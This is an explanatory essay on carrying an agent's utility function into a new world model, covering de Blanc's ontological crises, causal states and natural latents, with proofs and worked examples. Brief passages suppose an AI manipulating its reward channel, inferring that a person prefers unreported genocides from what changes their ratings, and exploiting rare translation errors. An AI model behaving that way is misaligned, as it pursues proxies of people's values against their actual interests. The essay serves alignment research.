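# Minimal predictive states and natural latents as targets for translating utility functions

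## Carrying a utility function into a new world model

Decision theory describes an agent by what it expects, which comes from its world model, and what it wants, which is given by its utility function. A world model, also called an ontology, is the set of variables and probabilities the agent uses to describe and predict its environment. A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for better ones. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the agent's probabilities. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that machine learning has no precise definition of "world model". The broad definition used here includes both a physicist's equations and a parent's idea of why a child is ill.

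Suppose the child has a fever. The thermometer reading is an observable, meaning the parent can read its value directly. The infection is a latent variable, which the parent infers from the reading, the flushed cheeks and the cough. In the parent's model, an infection makes a high reading likely. The utility function takes the infection as its input and assigns 1 to a healthy child and 0 to a sick one. Holding the thermometer under a cold tap would lower the reading, but the utility would stay the same because the child would still be infected.

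Whether a variable is latent depends on the agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of Neptune, which was a latent variable in astronomers' model of the solar system while they could only infer its existence.

A utility function may refer to things that a new world model does not contain. For example, physicians once explained fevers by an imbalance of bodily humours, but a physician whose goal was to restore that balance would find no humours in bacteriology. Carrying the goal over requires a utility translation, which rewrites a utility function defined on one world model as a function on another. Many translations can fit the same predictions and still disagree about which outcomes are good. One possible solution is to restate the utility function on a canonical target, meaning an object that both world models determine uniquely.

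### A map from new states to old ones

An agent that replaces its model in this way faces an ontological crisis, a term de Blanc uses in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that has been taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, its predictions improve, but its goal is not defined in the new model's terms.

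Designers can avoid the crisis by defining utility over the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model the agent adopts. AIXI, a theoretical agent, does this by maximising the values it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for these that the agent may learn to manipulate. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) also makes utility depend on the environment. The agent infers a model from its interactions, then computes utility from that model. The designers must therefore write the utility function before the model exists, as a specification to match against the model's structures, and someone still has to define what counts as a match.

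De Blanc's answer applies to finite state models, which have a finite set of hidden states. At each time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading with fixed probabilities. A matrix T<sup>x</sup> for each action x holds the transition probabilities, and a matrix A holds the probabilities of the readings. The agent's sensors and available actions are the same in the old model O₀ and the new model O₁.

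De Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, so that the agent can give the new state the old state's utility. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which applies φ and then U. The map may be stochastic. If φ sends a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, the new state gets the weighted average of their utilities. De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on their labels. If the two models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in labels, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one.

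To score a candidate, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. φ translates a state of the new model into the old model, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and φ⁻¹ translates the result back. This result should match the new model's direct prediction. The same test applies in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings after φ or φ⁻¹ translates the states.

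The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)), the average cost in bits of predicting with probabilities Q when the true ones are P. It is zero only when P and Q agree, and it is not symmetric: if P gives heads for certain and Q gives even odds, D(P‖Q) is one bit and D(Q‖P) is infinite. De Blanc treats each column of a matrix as a probability distribution, adds up the divergences of the columns, and picks the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

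Σ<sub>x</sub> D(T₁<sup>x</sup> ‖ φ⁻¹T₀<sup>x</sup>φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ<sub>x</sub> D(T₀<sup>x</sup> ‖ φT₁<sup>x</sup>φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The sensor terms in the paper's printed formula multiply matrices of incompatible sizes; the formula above follows its prose.)

De Blanc tried the criterion on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, can step left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search ten times, each time starting from a random map and repeatedly making small improvements. The best map sent each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It sent the second and fourth cells to the old second and third cells, and split the middle cell almost evenly between those two. U∘φ therefore gives 1 to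 the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is the intuitive result.

De Blanc adds that mapping a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. The example is also easy, because the goal concerns a state with its own sensor reading. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of its four cells, the same φ would give the middle cell a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth cell a utility of 1, which is much less clearly what the agent wanted. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models.

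### Two maps with the same predictions

A smaller example shows where the criterion is not enough to determine the translation. A coin lies in a sealed box. The agent can wait or turn the box over, which also turns the coin over. The agent's only sensor always reads "closed". The old model has two states, heads up and tails up, with utilities 1 and 0. In the new model, the coin is a magnetised disc with its north face up (N) or its south face up (S), and the model does not record which face is heads. In both models, waiting keeps the state the same and turning the box over switches it.

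| Map φ | Divergence | Utility of N | Utility of S | Best action if N has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N to heads, S to tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | wait |
| N to tails, S to heads | 0 | 0 | 1 | turn the box |

Both maps reproduce every transition and every reading, so both reach the lowest possible score, but they lead to opposite actions. Sending each new state to heads or tails with equal probability would hedge between them, but setting both maps to even odds raises the score to 8 bits. De Blanc's search would end at one exact map or the other, depending on its random starting values. More evidence would not help, since no sequence of actions produces a reading that favours one map. The number of tied maps grows fast with the number of states. If n hidden states never change and all look alike, n! maps fit perfectly, which is 24 for four states.

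In the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the paper uses the KL divergence, which is asymmetric. The result in the coin example does not depend on that choice, because any measure of distance gives zero for a perfect fit. Another reader thought it premature to search for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions about ontologies remain open. The coin example partly supports this objection, because a better optimiser would find the same two answers.

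This problem is not limited to finite state models. Statisticians call a component of a model identifiable if the available data determine it, and latent variables often aren't identifiable. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) points out that latent-variable models commonly allow transformations, such as swapping entities or rescaling a variable, that leave the probabilities of the observables unchanged. It concludes that a claim of identifiability has to specify both the component and its intended use. Swapping N and S doesn't affect forecasts, but it reverses the agent's goal if the utility function is defined on the hidden states.

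### The pointers problem

Humans are in a similar position to de Blanc's agent. *Ontological crisis in humans* says that to catch up with science, people would have to rebuild their world model on actual physics and translate their utility functions to the states of the new model. It adds, "We currently have little idea how to accomplish this". In practice, people keep their everyday model and use physics for particular calculations, so they never have to decide which patterns of moving particles amount to pain.

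An AI system that acts for a person must translate the person's goals from the person's world model into the one it plans with. In *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher John Wentworth represents the person as an ideal agent who has a causal model of the world and picks actions by expected utility. Most variables in such a model are latent. The person infers trees, cars and other people from light and sound, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Human values take these latent variables as inputs, including some that the person will never estimate, such as the happiness of people they will never meet.

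The values also concern the true state of the latent variables. People want others to be happy, and believing them happy is no substitute. Wentworth illustrates this with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. If the pictures do not show it, the person ranks that world no lower than a peaceful one; if a few show mass graves, probably in news broadcasts, the person ranks it lower. The AI may then conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news, because it has learned what changes the person's estimate of the world. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead would be better only if the person had an accurate model and unlimited computing power. The person's model may also be unable to represent some actions, just as a premodern person's model could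 not have represented genetic engineering.

Wentworth defines the pointers problem as the question of which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model, and what "correspond" means. It is called the pointers problem because, to the agent, a latent variable seems to point at a real thing. Without an answer, the AI has to plan either with the human model, which may predict badly, or with its own model, in which the inputs to human values may be undefined.

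Some latent variables have no referent. For example, a person may want ghosts to actually be happy when there are no ghosts. The AI could ignore this value because a ghost that does not exist cannot be unhappy. That works for a person whose utility function already covers a world without ghosts. It works less well for someone who tells the truth and looks after relatives for the sake of their ancestors' ghosts, and who has never considered what would matter if those ghosts did not exist. In that case, the old model does not determine the right translation.

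Other latent variables are more likely to carry over to a new world model. The concept of a tree describes a pattern found all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth takes this predictive power as a sign that the concept corresponds to something outside the mind.

### A proposal in three steps

If predictive power marks the concepts that refer to something, two models might share the parts that make their predictions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from the opposite worry, traced to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make all the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. It then presents evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate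 meanings before they hear the word, and different neural networks largely arrive at similar internal representations.

The proposal under examination turns this hope into a procedure:

1. Reduce each model to an object that its predictions determine uniquely, apart from labels.
2. Restate the utility function on that object, by finding a function u on its elements that returns the original utility of every state in the old model.
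3. Read the utility function off in the new model: find the element to which each new state belongs, match it with its counterpart from the old model, and assign the state that counterpart's utility.

Let r₀ and r₁ be the reductions of the old and new models, and let β match each element of the new reduction to an element of the old one. Translation requires a function u such that the old utility function U equals u∘r₀. The translated utility function is then u∘β∘r₁.

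Carrying over a utility function requires the matching β to be unique, as well as the reduced object being unique apart from labels. The two models of the coin differ only in labels, yet they can be matched in two ways. For β to be unique, each element of the reduced object must relate to the observables in a different way. U must also give the same number to any states that the reduction merges, or no function u on the reduced object can reproduce it. Heads and tails in the sealed box predict the same readings after every sequence of actions, so a reduction that keeps only predictive differences merges them. This removes the ambiguity between the two matchings, but it also removes the preference for heads.

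Wentworth has proposed natural latents for this purpose. A natural latent is a latent variable that makes two parts of the world conditionally independent and can be recovered from either part alone. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't change the probabilities you assign to the other. The recovery can be approximate. Wentworth and Lorell measure its error by entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable's value in bits, −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a two-headed one. Their 2025 paper proves results about when one agent's latents are functions of another's and does not discuss utility functions. Wentworth makes the link to values in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), where he offers natural latents as a tool for the pointers problem, which is how to connect an AI's goals to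 the concepts in which humans express theirs. He says natural latents can establish, in at least some cases, that a structure in one mind matches a structure in the other. He calls them a fairly low-level tool and expects everyday concepts such as cars and trees to need more complicated structures built from several latents. *The Plan*, a progress update for 2025, describes natural latents as "a major foothold" on the underlying problem, though the main focus of the work had by then moved elsewhere.

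Causal states, which are classes of past histories that all give the same probabilities for the future, have no comparable advocate. They come from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction developed in physics, which Adam Shai and Paul Riechers apply to neural networks with safety in mind. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), they described their aims as a better scientific basis for decisions about AI, benchmarks for tools that interpret networks, sounder tests of capabilities, and predictions of how a network behaves outside its training data. Translating values was not among these aims, and a search found no explicit advocate of causal states for that purpose. The case for causal states as a canonical target is therefore an inference from the mathematical fact that they are the unique smallest objects that predict as well as the whole past does.

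## Causal states and why they are unique

Predicting a sequence's future rarely requires its whole past. Suppose tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. A forecaster with fifty years of daily records can discard all but the last entry and forecast just as well. The last entry is a statistic, meaning a function of the data. It is a sufficient statistic for the prediction target, here all future weather, because it predicts that target as well as the full records do.

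Shalizi and Shalizi (2004), in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, define sufficiency in terms of information. The conditional entropy H[X|Y] is the average uncertainty left about X once you know Y. The mutual information I[X;Y] = H[X] − H[X|Y] is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. A statistic η assigns a value to every past, and it cannot carry more information about the future than the past itself does:

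I[η(past); future] ≤ I[past; future].

The statistic is sufficient when the two sides are equal, in which case any two pasts with the same value of η give the same probabilities for the future.

Many statistics are sufficient, including the last two weather entries and the complete records. You can compute a minimal sufficient statistic from every other sufficient statistic. Today's weather may not be minimal. If rain and snow lead to the same forecast for every later day, a statistic that lumps them together as "wet" is still sufficient, but you cannot tell from "wet" whether it rained or snowed.

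A minimal sufficient statistic is unique up to relabeling. If η and η′ are both minimal, you can compute each from the other, so their values correspond one to one. We still need to show that a sequence has a minimal sufficient statistic, and causal states provide one.

### Grouping pasts by their futures

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, treat two pasts x and y as equivalent when

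P(future | past = x) = P(future | past = y)

for every possible future. A causal state is a class of equivalent pasts, and the function ε sends each past to its class. Every causal state therefore comes with a label, a set of histories and a probability distribution over futures. The label is arbitrary. The distribution is not, and no two causal states share one, since pasts with the same distribution belong to the same class by definition.

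We can build the classes one step at a time by grouping pasts that give the same prediction for the next symbol, then splitting any group whose members give different predictions for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. In the repeating sequence 001001001…, a past ending in 1 and a past ending in 10 are both followed by 0, so they start in the same group. The second step separates them, because the next two symbols are 00 after a past ending in 1 and 01 after a past ending in 10. A forecaster who cared only about the next symbol could leave them together, so the grouping depends on the prediction target, which for causal states is the whole future.

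The proofs assume that the sequence moves in discrete steps, takes discrete values and is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time. They also assume that the forecaster knows the exact probabilities and uses only the sequence's past. Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in Hume's weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another, and Shalizi and Shalizi say it is unclear whether the states are causal in any stronger sense.

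### The Even process

A standard example is the Even process, a random sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones between any two zeros come in blocks of even length. The string 0110011110 can occur, but 010 cannot. To forecast it, you need to know only whether the number of ones since the last zero is even or odd.

| State | Next symbol is 0 | Next symbol is 1 | Long-run probability |
|---|---|---|---|
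| Even | probability 1/2, stay in Even | probability 1/2, go to Odd | 2/3 |
| Odd | never | certain, go to Even | 1/3 |

The last column follows from the other two. The sequence enters Odd on half of its visits to Even and leaves again after one step, so it spends half as much time in Odd as in Even. Storing the current state takes

−(2/3) log₂ (2/3) − (1/3) log₂ (1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits

on average. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this quantity, the entropy of the causal states, the statistical complexity of the process.

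A result that Shalizi and Shalizi use confirms that Even and Odd are the causal states. If a statistic predicts the next symbol as well as the whole past does, and you can update it from its current value and the next symbol alone, then it is sufficient for the entire future. The parity of the current run of ones meets both conditions. The two states also give different forecasts, so they cannot be merged.

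No fixed window of recent symbols is always enough to tell whether the process is in Even or Odd. If you remember only the last hundred symbols and they are all ones, you cannot tell whether an even or odd number of ones came before them in the run. An observer who starts watching partway through and has seen only ones has the same problem until the first zero. Even and Odd are called recurrent causal states because the process keeps returning to them. The new observer passes through transient states first.

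### Four results

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare causal states with every other way of dividing the pasts into groups.

*Causal states predict as well as the whole past.* Under any grouping of pasts, the past determines its group, so knowing only the group leaves at least as much uncertainty about the future as knowing the past itself. That is, H[next L symbols | group] ≥ H[next L symbols | past] for any length L. Causal states make the two sides equal because, by definition, all pasts in the same causal state give the same probabilities for the future.

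*Every equally good predictor refines the causal states.* If another predictor grouped together pasts from two different causal states, its forecast for that group would be a weighted average of two different distributions. The entropy of such an average is higher than the weighted average of the entropies, so the predictor would do worse. In the Even process, a forecaster who ignores parity gives the next symbol a 1/3 chance of being 0, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. (Storing the causal state also takes 0.918 bits, because the two states have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.) A forecaster who tracks parity has one bit of uncertainty in Even and none in Odd, an average of 0.667 bits. So each group in an equally good predictor must lie inside a single causal state, and knowing the group is enough to determine the causal state.

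For example, a forecaster could count the number of ones since the last zero. The count predicts perfectly well, and its parity gives the causal state, but it splits Even into 0, 2, 4 and so on, and Odd into 1, 3, 5 and so on.

*Causal states are the smallest such predictor.* A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable. The causal state is a function of any equally good predictor, so that predictor's entropy is at least as high. Storing the exact count of ones takes 2.918 bits on average, two more than storing parity, and the extra bits do not improve any forecast. Causal states also minimize the number of states. *Strong and Weak Optimizations in Classical and Quantum Models of Stochastic Processes* (2018) describes them as minimal by both measures among finite predictive models.

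*Any rival of the same size is the same partition.* Let S be the causal state and R the state of an equally good rival. An identity from information theory links them:

H[S] − H[S|R] = H[R] − H[R|S].

The rival determines the causal state, so H[S|R] = 0. If the two also have the same entropy, then H[R|S] = 0 as well, so the causal state determines the rival and each is a relabelling of the other. Unlike the pairing of minimal sufficient statistics described earlier, this argument needs the entropies to be finite, because it subtracts them.

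All of this holds up to events of probability zero. For example, the Even process produces an infinite past of all ones with probability zero, and such a past has no last zero to count from. Two optimal predictors could assign it to different states, one to Even and the other to Odd, and their forecasts would still agree with probability one.

The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form the ε-machine of the process. In an ε-machine, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state, a property that *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls unifilarity. An agent can therefore update its causal state without storing old symbols. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that the state transitions of an equally good predictor are never less random than those of the ε-machine.

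An agent that does not know the probabilities in advance can estimate the states from data. Shalizi and Shalizi's algorithm, CSSR, starts with a single state and examines longer and longer recent histories. When a statistical test shows that a history leads to different predictions than its current state, the algorithm moves the history to a state that fits or creates a new one. Finally, it splits states until the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. If the process has finitely many causal states and some finite recent history can identify each of them, the probability of assigning a history to the wrong state falls to zero as the amount of data grows. Two agents with enough data from such a process should therefore arrive at the same partition, even if they began with different models.

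### What "up to isomorphism" buys

Uniqueness up to isomorphism does not determine how the states are labeled. Translating utilities between two models also requires a unique matching between their sets of labels, and the two models of the coin in the sealed box had no unique matching.

Suppose Ana and Bo both observe the Even process. Ana calls its states A and B, and Bo calls them 7 and 12. After a history that ends in 0, Ana says the process is in A and Bo says it is in 7, so A matches 7. If the next symbol is 1, Ana says B and Bo says 12, so B matches 12. No other matching is possible, because each label stands for a set of histories, and both of them can see the histories. If Ana's utility function gives 1 to A and 0 to B, Bo can read it as giving 1 to 7 and 0 to 12.

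Each causal state has its own distribution over futures, so Ana and Bo can pair the states that give the same forecasts, even if they watched different stretches of the sequence. Because these distributions differ, causal states meet the condition that each element of the reduced object relate to the observables in a different way.

The agents must agree on the probabilities as well as share the data, since ε groups histories by the forecasts they support. If Bo's model gave a 1 in 100 chance of a zero after an odd number of ones, his states would have different distributions from Ana's, and pairing them by forecast would be approximate at best.

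Without shared observables, the matching between causal states is no longer fixed. Suppose Ana watches a light that alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while Bo has a different sensor that alternates between red and green. Each process has two causal states with probability 1/2, and each state always leads to the other. Matching "last saw 0" with "last saw red" preserves every transition, but so does matching it with "last saw green", and nothing in the two ε-machines favours either matching. The Even process avoids this ambiguity because its states have unequal probabilities, which only one matching preserves. But Bo would still have to assume that his sensor tracks the same thing as Ana's, because two unrelated processes can have identical ε-machines.

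The sealed box has a single causal state, even in versions of the theory that treat actions as inputs. This makes the matching unique, but no utility function on that one state can rank heads above tails.

### Variables that are not functions of the past

The theorems compare only summaries of the observed past, so the uniqueness of causal states guarantees nothing about the many latent variables that are not such summaries. For example, a child's infection affects thermometer readings, but no set of readings can show for certain whether the child is infected.

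*The Ammann Hypothesis* gives a simple example in which a hidden source switches between two states, A and B. The source emits a 1 when it moves from B to A, and a 0 when it stays in A, moves from A to B, or stays in B. After a 1, the source is always in A. If each available move has probability 1/2, then after n zeros since the last 1, the source is in B with probability n/(n + 1), and the next symbol is a 1 with probability n/(2n + 2). This probability is different for every n, so the process has infinitely many causal states, one for each possible count of zeros. Storing the current count takes about 2.71 bits, while storing the source's own state takes one bit, since A and B are equally likely.

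In this example the causal state amounts to a belief about whether the source is in A or B, with a probability for each. An agent whose utility is 1 in B and 0 in A can compute its expected utility from the causal state, but it cannot determine from it which state the source is in.

A hidden Markov model has hidden states and emits symbols at random. Löhr (2010), in *Models of Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes and Associated Complexity Measures*, observes that loose claims of minimality had led people to mistake the ε-machine for the smallest hidden Markov model of a process, although counterexamples had long been known. He proves that the ε-machine is the smallest such model in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. This result does not cover the two-state source, which may stay in A or move to B after emitting a 0 from A.

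A forecaster can use these smaller models. In *Non-sufficient Memories That Are Sufficient for Prediction*, Löhr and Ay (2009) propose a notion of prediction that does not require sufficiency, and report that the resulting models can be substantially smaller than the ε-machine. Their earlier paper, *On the Generative Nature of Prediction* (2008), describes such a model as one that can generate the process. The forecaster uses the past to calculate the probability of each hidden state, draws a state according to those probabilities, and runs the model forward from there. Averaged over the draws, the simulated futures have exactly the right probabilities.

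*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (2017) analyses an example of Löhr's, a sequence of zeros and ones in which each symbol differs from the one before with probability p. The causal states are "last symbol was 0" and "last symbol was 1", each with probability 1/2, so their entropy is one bit. Löhr's generator has three states, with probabilities 1/2 − p, 2p and 1/2 − p, and their entropy is below one bit when p is between about 0.386 and 0.5.

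With p = 0.45, a generator with these state probabilities moves after each symbol to one of two kinds of state. With probability 0.9 it moves to a state that tosses a fair coin for the next symbol, and with probability 0.1 to a state that repeats the last one. The next symbol is then the same as the last with probability 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, as required. The generator has more states than the ε-machine, but it spends most of its time in the coin-tossing state, so its state takes only 0.569 bits to store.

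This saving makes the forecasts less accurate. Suppose the last symbol was 0 and the forecaster draws the state that repeats it. The forecast is then 0 with certainty, although the correct probability is 0.55. If the forecaster draws the coin-tossing state instead, the forecast is 0.5 and the last symbol is lost. On average, the drawn state keeps a tenth of the information that the past holds about the future, so it is not a sufficient statistic. A single draw is enough to simulate a typical future, but it does not give the probabilities that an agent needs to compute expected utilities.

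Löhr extends the theory to memories that are random functions of the past, and finds that any sufficient memory of this kind still determines the causal state, except on events of probability zero. Randomness in the memory therefore does not explain the smaller size. A forecaster can store less than the causal state only by giving up sufficiency or by using information from outside the past, such as the actual state of the source.

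The advantage of a random draw persists when forecasts may contain small errors. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, study models that must generate a long continuation one symbol at a time. If the model's own output determines its state, small errors add up, and the memory needed for the two-state sources they analyse grows logarithmically with the continuation's length. If the model instead draws a private hidden state once and runs the hidden dynamics from there, the memory needed does not depend on the length. Their results also bear on sources with infinitely many causal states, where a finite agent has to round its belief. Different rounding schemes give different states, so two agents may no longer share an exact partition.

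Löhr and Ay's result concerns size, and the uniqueness theorem does not carry over to the smaller models. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* gives a formula for all the two-state generators of a two-symbol sequence in which each symbol depends only on the last. There is a continuous family of them. For the sequence with p = 0.45, two members of the family tie for the lowest entropy, about 0.44 bits, which is less than Löhr's three-state generator needs:

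| Generator | Common state (probability 10/11) | Rare state (probability 1/11) | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | emits 1 with probability 0.45 | always emits 1 | common | common 9/11, rare 2/11 |
| G′ | emits 1 with probability 0.55 | always emits 0 | common 9/11, rare 2/11 | common |

The two generators assign the same probability to every finite string, so no amount of data can distinguish them. They differ in more than labels, because the rare state of G guarantees a 1 and the rare state of G′ guarantees a 0. An agent that used G as its world model and valued its rare state would find nothing equivalent in G′. Matching the two rare states would preserve the state probabilities but change the guaranteed symbol from 1 to 0. Both generators have the same two causal states, but the agent could not restate its goal in terms of those either, since the last symbol does not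 determine whether the source is in its rare state.

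## Natural latents and guaranteed translation

Wentworth and Lorell allow latent variables that are not summaries of the observed past. They ask when one agent can be certain that its latent is a function of another agent's, no matter which latent the other agent uses.

### Two agents and two observables

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment, and both models contain the observables X₁ and X₂. It helps to picture these as two parts of the world separated in space or time, though the mathematics does not require it. Alice's model also has a latent variable Λ<sub>A</sub>, and Bob's has Λ<sub>B</sub>. Two assumptions connect the models:

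- *Agreement.* Alice and Bob give the same probability to every pair of values of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about anything else.
- *Mediation.* In each agent's model, the observables are independent given the latent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). The latent then accounts for everything the two observables have in common.

Suppose someone picks an English, Arabic or Hindi dictionary at random and draws two words from it with replacement. The two words are the observables. They are dependent, because if the first is Arabic, the second must be too. But once you know the language, the first word doesn't help you predict the second, so the language mediates between them.

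The language also satisfies redundancy, the condition that you can recover the latent from each observable alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, which in this case both identify the script. A natural latent has both properties, and it is easy to find variables with only one of them:

| Variable | Mediates between the words | Recoverable from either word |
|---|---|---|
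| The language | yes | yes |
| The language together with the first word | yes | no |
| Whether the language is English | no | yes |

The last variable fails to mediate because two words that are not English are still either both Arabic or both Hindi.

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a gas at thermal equilibrium. Any chunk much larger than a molecule gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are nearly independent once you know the temperature.

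### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that, for two latents Λ and Λ′ over the same observables, if Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell explain it by treating the mediator as the only route for information from X₁ to X₂. Anything you can learn from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone must have passed through the mediator, so you can learn it from the mediator too.

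In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given that value. If q is the conditional probability that Λ′ takes some value, then q = q × q, so q is 0 or 1. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′.

Three results follow for any natural latent:

- *Minimality.* A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. No mediator contains less information.
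- *Maximality.* A natural latent mediates, so it determines every redundant variable. No redundant variable contains more information.
- *Isomorphism.* If two latents over the same observables are both natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in labels.

### The translation theorem

If Λ<sub>A</sub> is natural, Alice has her guarantee, because minimality makes Λ<sub>A</sub> a function of every mediator Λ<sub>B</sub> that Bob might use.

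The converse also holds. X₁ is a mediator, because it is fixed once you condition on it and so carries no further information about X₂. X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. Bob could use either observable as his latent, so Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices. Her latent must therefore be a function of each observable alone, which is the redundancy condition. It also mediates by assumption, so it is natural. (Without that assumption Alice could choose a constant, which is trivially a function of every latent.) Given agreement and mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

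For a utility function, this result is stronger than the uniqueness of causal states, because Bob's latent doesn't have to be natural or summarize the data. Suppose Alice's utility is 1 if the language is Arabic and 0 otherwise, while Bob's model has no variable for language and represents only the dictionary's serial number. Each serial number allows words in only one script, so Bob can work out which numbers Alice values. The words determine how serial numbers match languages, whereas the coin in the sealed box could be matched in a second way. In the box, where the sensor always reads "closed", the only exact natural latent between two readings is a constant.

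De Blanc's example looks like a favourable case. The agent wants to keep a region at a given temperature, then switches from classical to quantum physics. If both theories make the same predictions about two chunks of gas, and the quantum model has latents that explain how the chunks are related, those latents approximately determine the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept will carry over to future theories.

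The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, which the theorem doesn't specify. Bob's latent must also explain all the dependence between the two parts. Finally, the utility function must depend only on the natural latent, so the guarantee doesn't cover utility functions that value facts recorded in only one of the parts.

### Errors measured in bits

Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem's usefulness depends on what happens when its conditions hold only approximately. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the agent's joint distribution and the one in which X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. It equals the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information X₁ still gives about X₂ once you know Λ. The redundancy errors are H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂), the uncertainty about the latent Λ′ that remains after you see X₁ or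 X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate theorem with diagrams, attaching a copy of Λ′ to each observable and adding up the errors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* translates the theorem into statements about mutual information. In those terms a proof takes four lines:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

≤ I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁)

= I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) + H(Λ′ | X₁)

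≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂) + H(Λ′ | X₁).

The first line splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X₁ removes and a part that it leaves. The second adds X₂ to the mutual information term and drops Λ from the condition in the last term, and neither change can lower the total. The third separates X₂ out again, and the fourth uses the fact that no variable can remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than X₂ leaves. The uncertainty about the redundant variable is therefore at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

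In the paper's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches are X₁ and X₂, and the bias mediates between them exactly. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, which Carol can nearly always guess from the second.

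A script that sums over all 1,001² pairs of head counts gives a remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. A rough check gives a similar number. The second batch determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the first batch's median is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The probability of that is about 0.06, and the median then has up to one bit of uncertainty.

Counting the larger redundancy error twice gives a bound of about 0.12 bits on Carol's uncertainty about the median once she knows the bias. But the median of the first batch is an exact function of that batch, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.041 bits by a normal approximation, so even the looser bound is within a factor of three of it.

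*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) defines "approximately determined" as low conditional entropy and leaves open whether this implies that some function gives the right answer with high probability. It does, because a standard inequality shows that the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits. With a bound of 0.058 bits, someone who knows the bias can guess the median with an error rate below 3%. If a utility function runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the median, translating it through the bias changes its expected value by less than 0.03.

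The translation error is averaged over outcomes, weighted by their probability under the model. Even if the average is small, an agent that optimises the translated utility may seek out the rare outcomes in which the translation is wrong.

Carol's example illustrates the theorem, but neither of its latents is natural. By a large-sample approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. The median accounts for less than one bit of that, so it is a poor mediator. The bias is a real number, and a finite batch of flips cannot determine it exactly.

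### When a natural latent exists

Redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, which is a deterministic constraint linking the observables. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given this shared value. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if some f₁ and f₂ satisfy both conditions.

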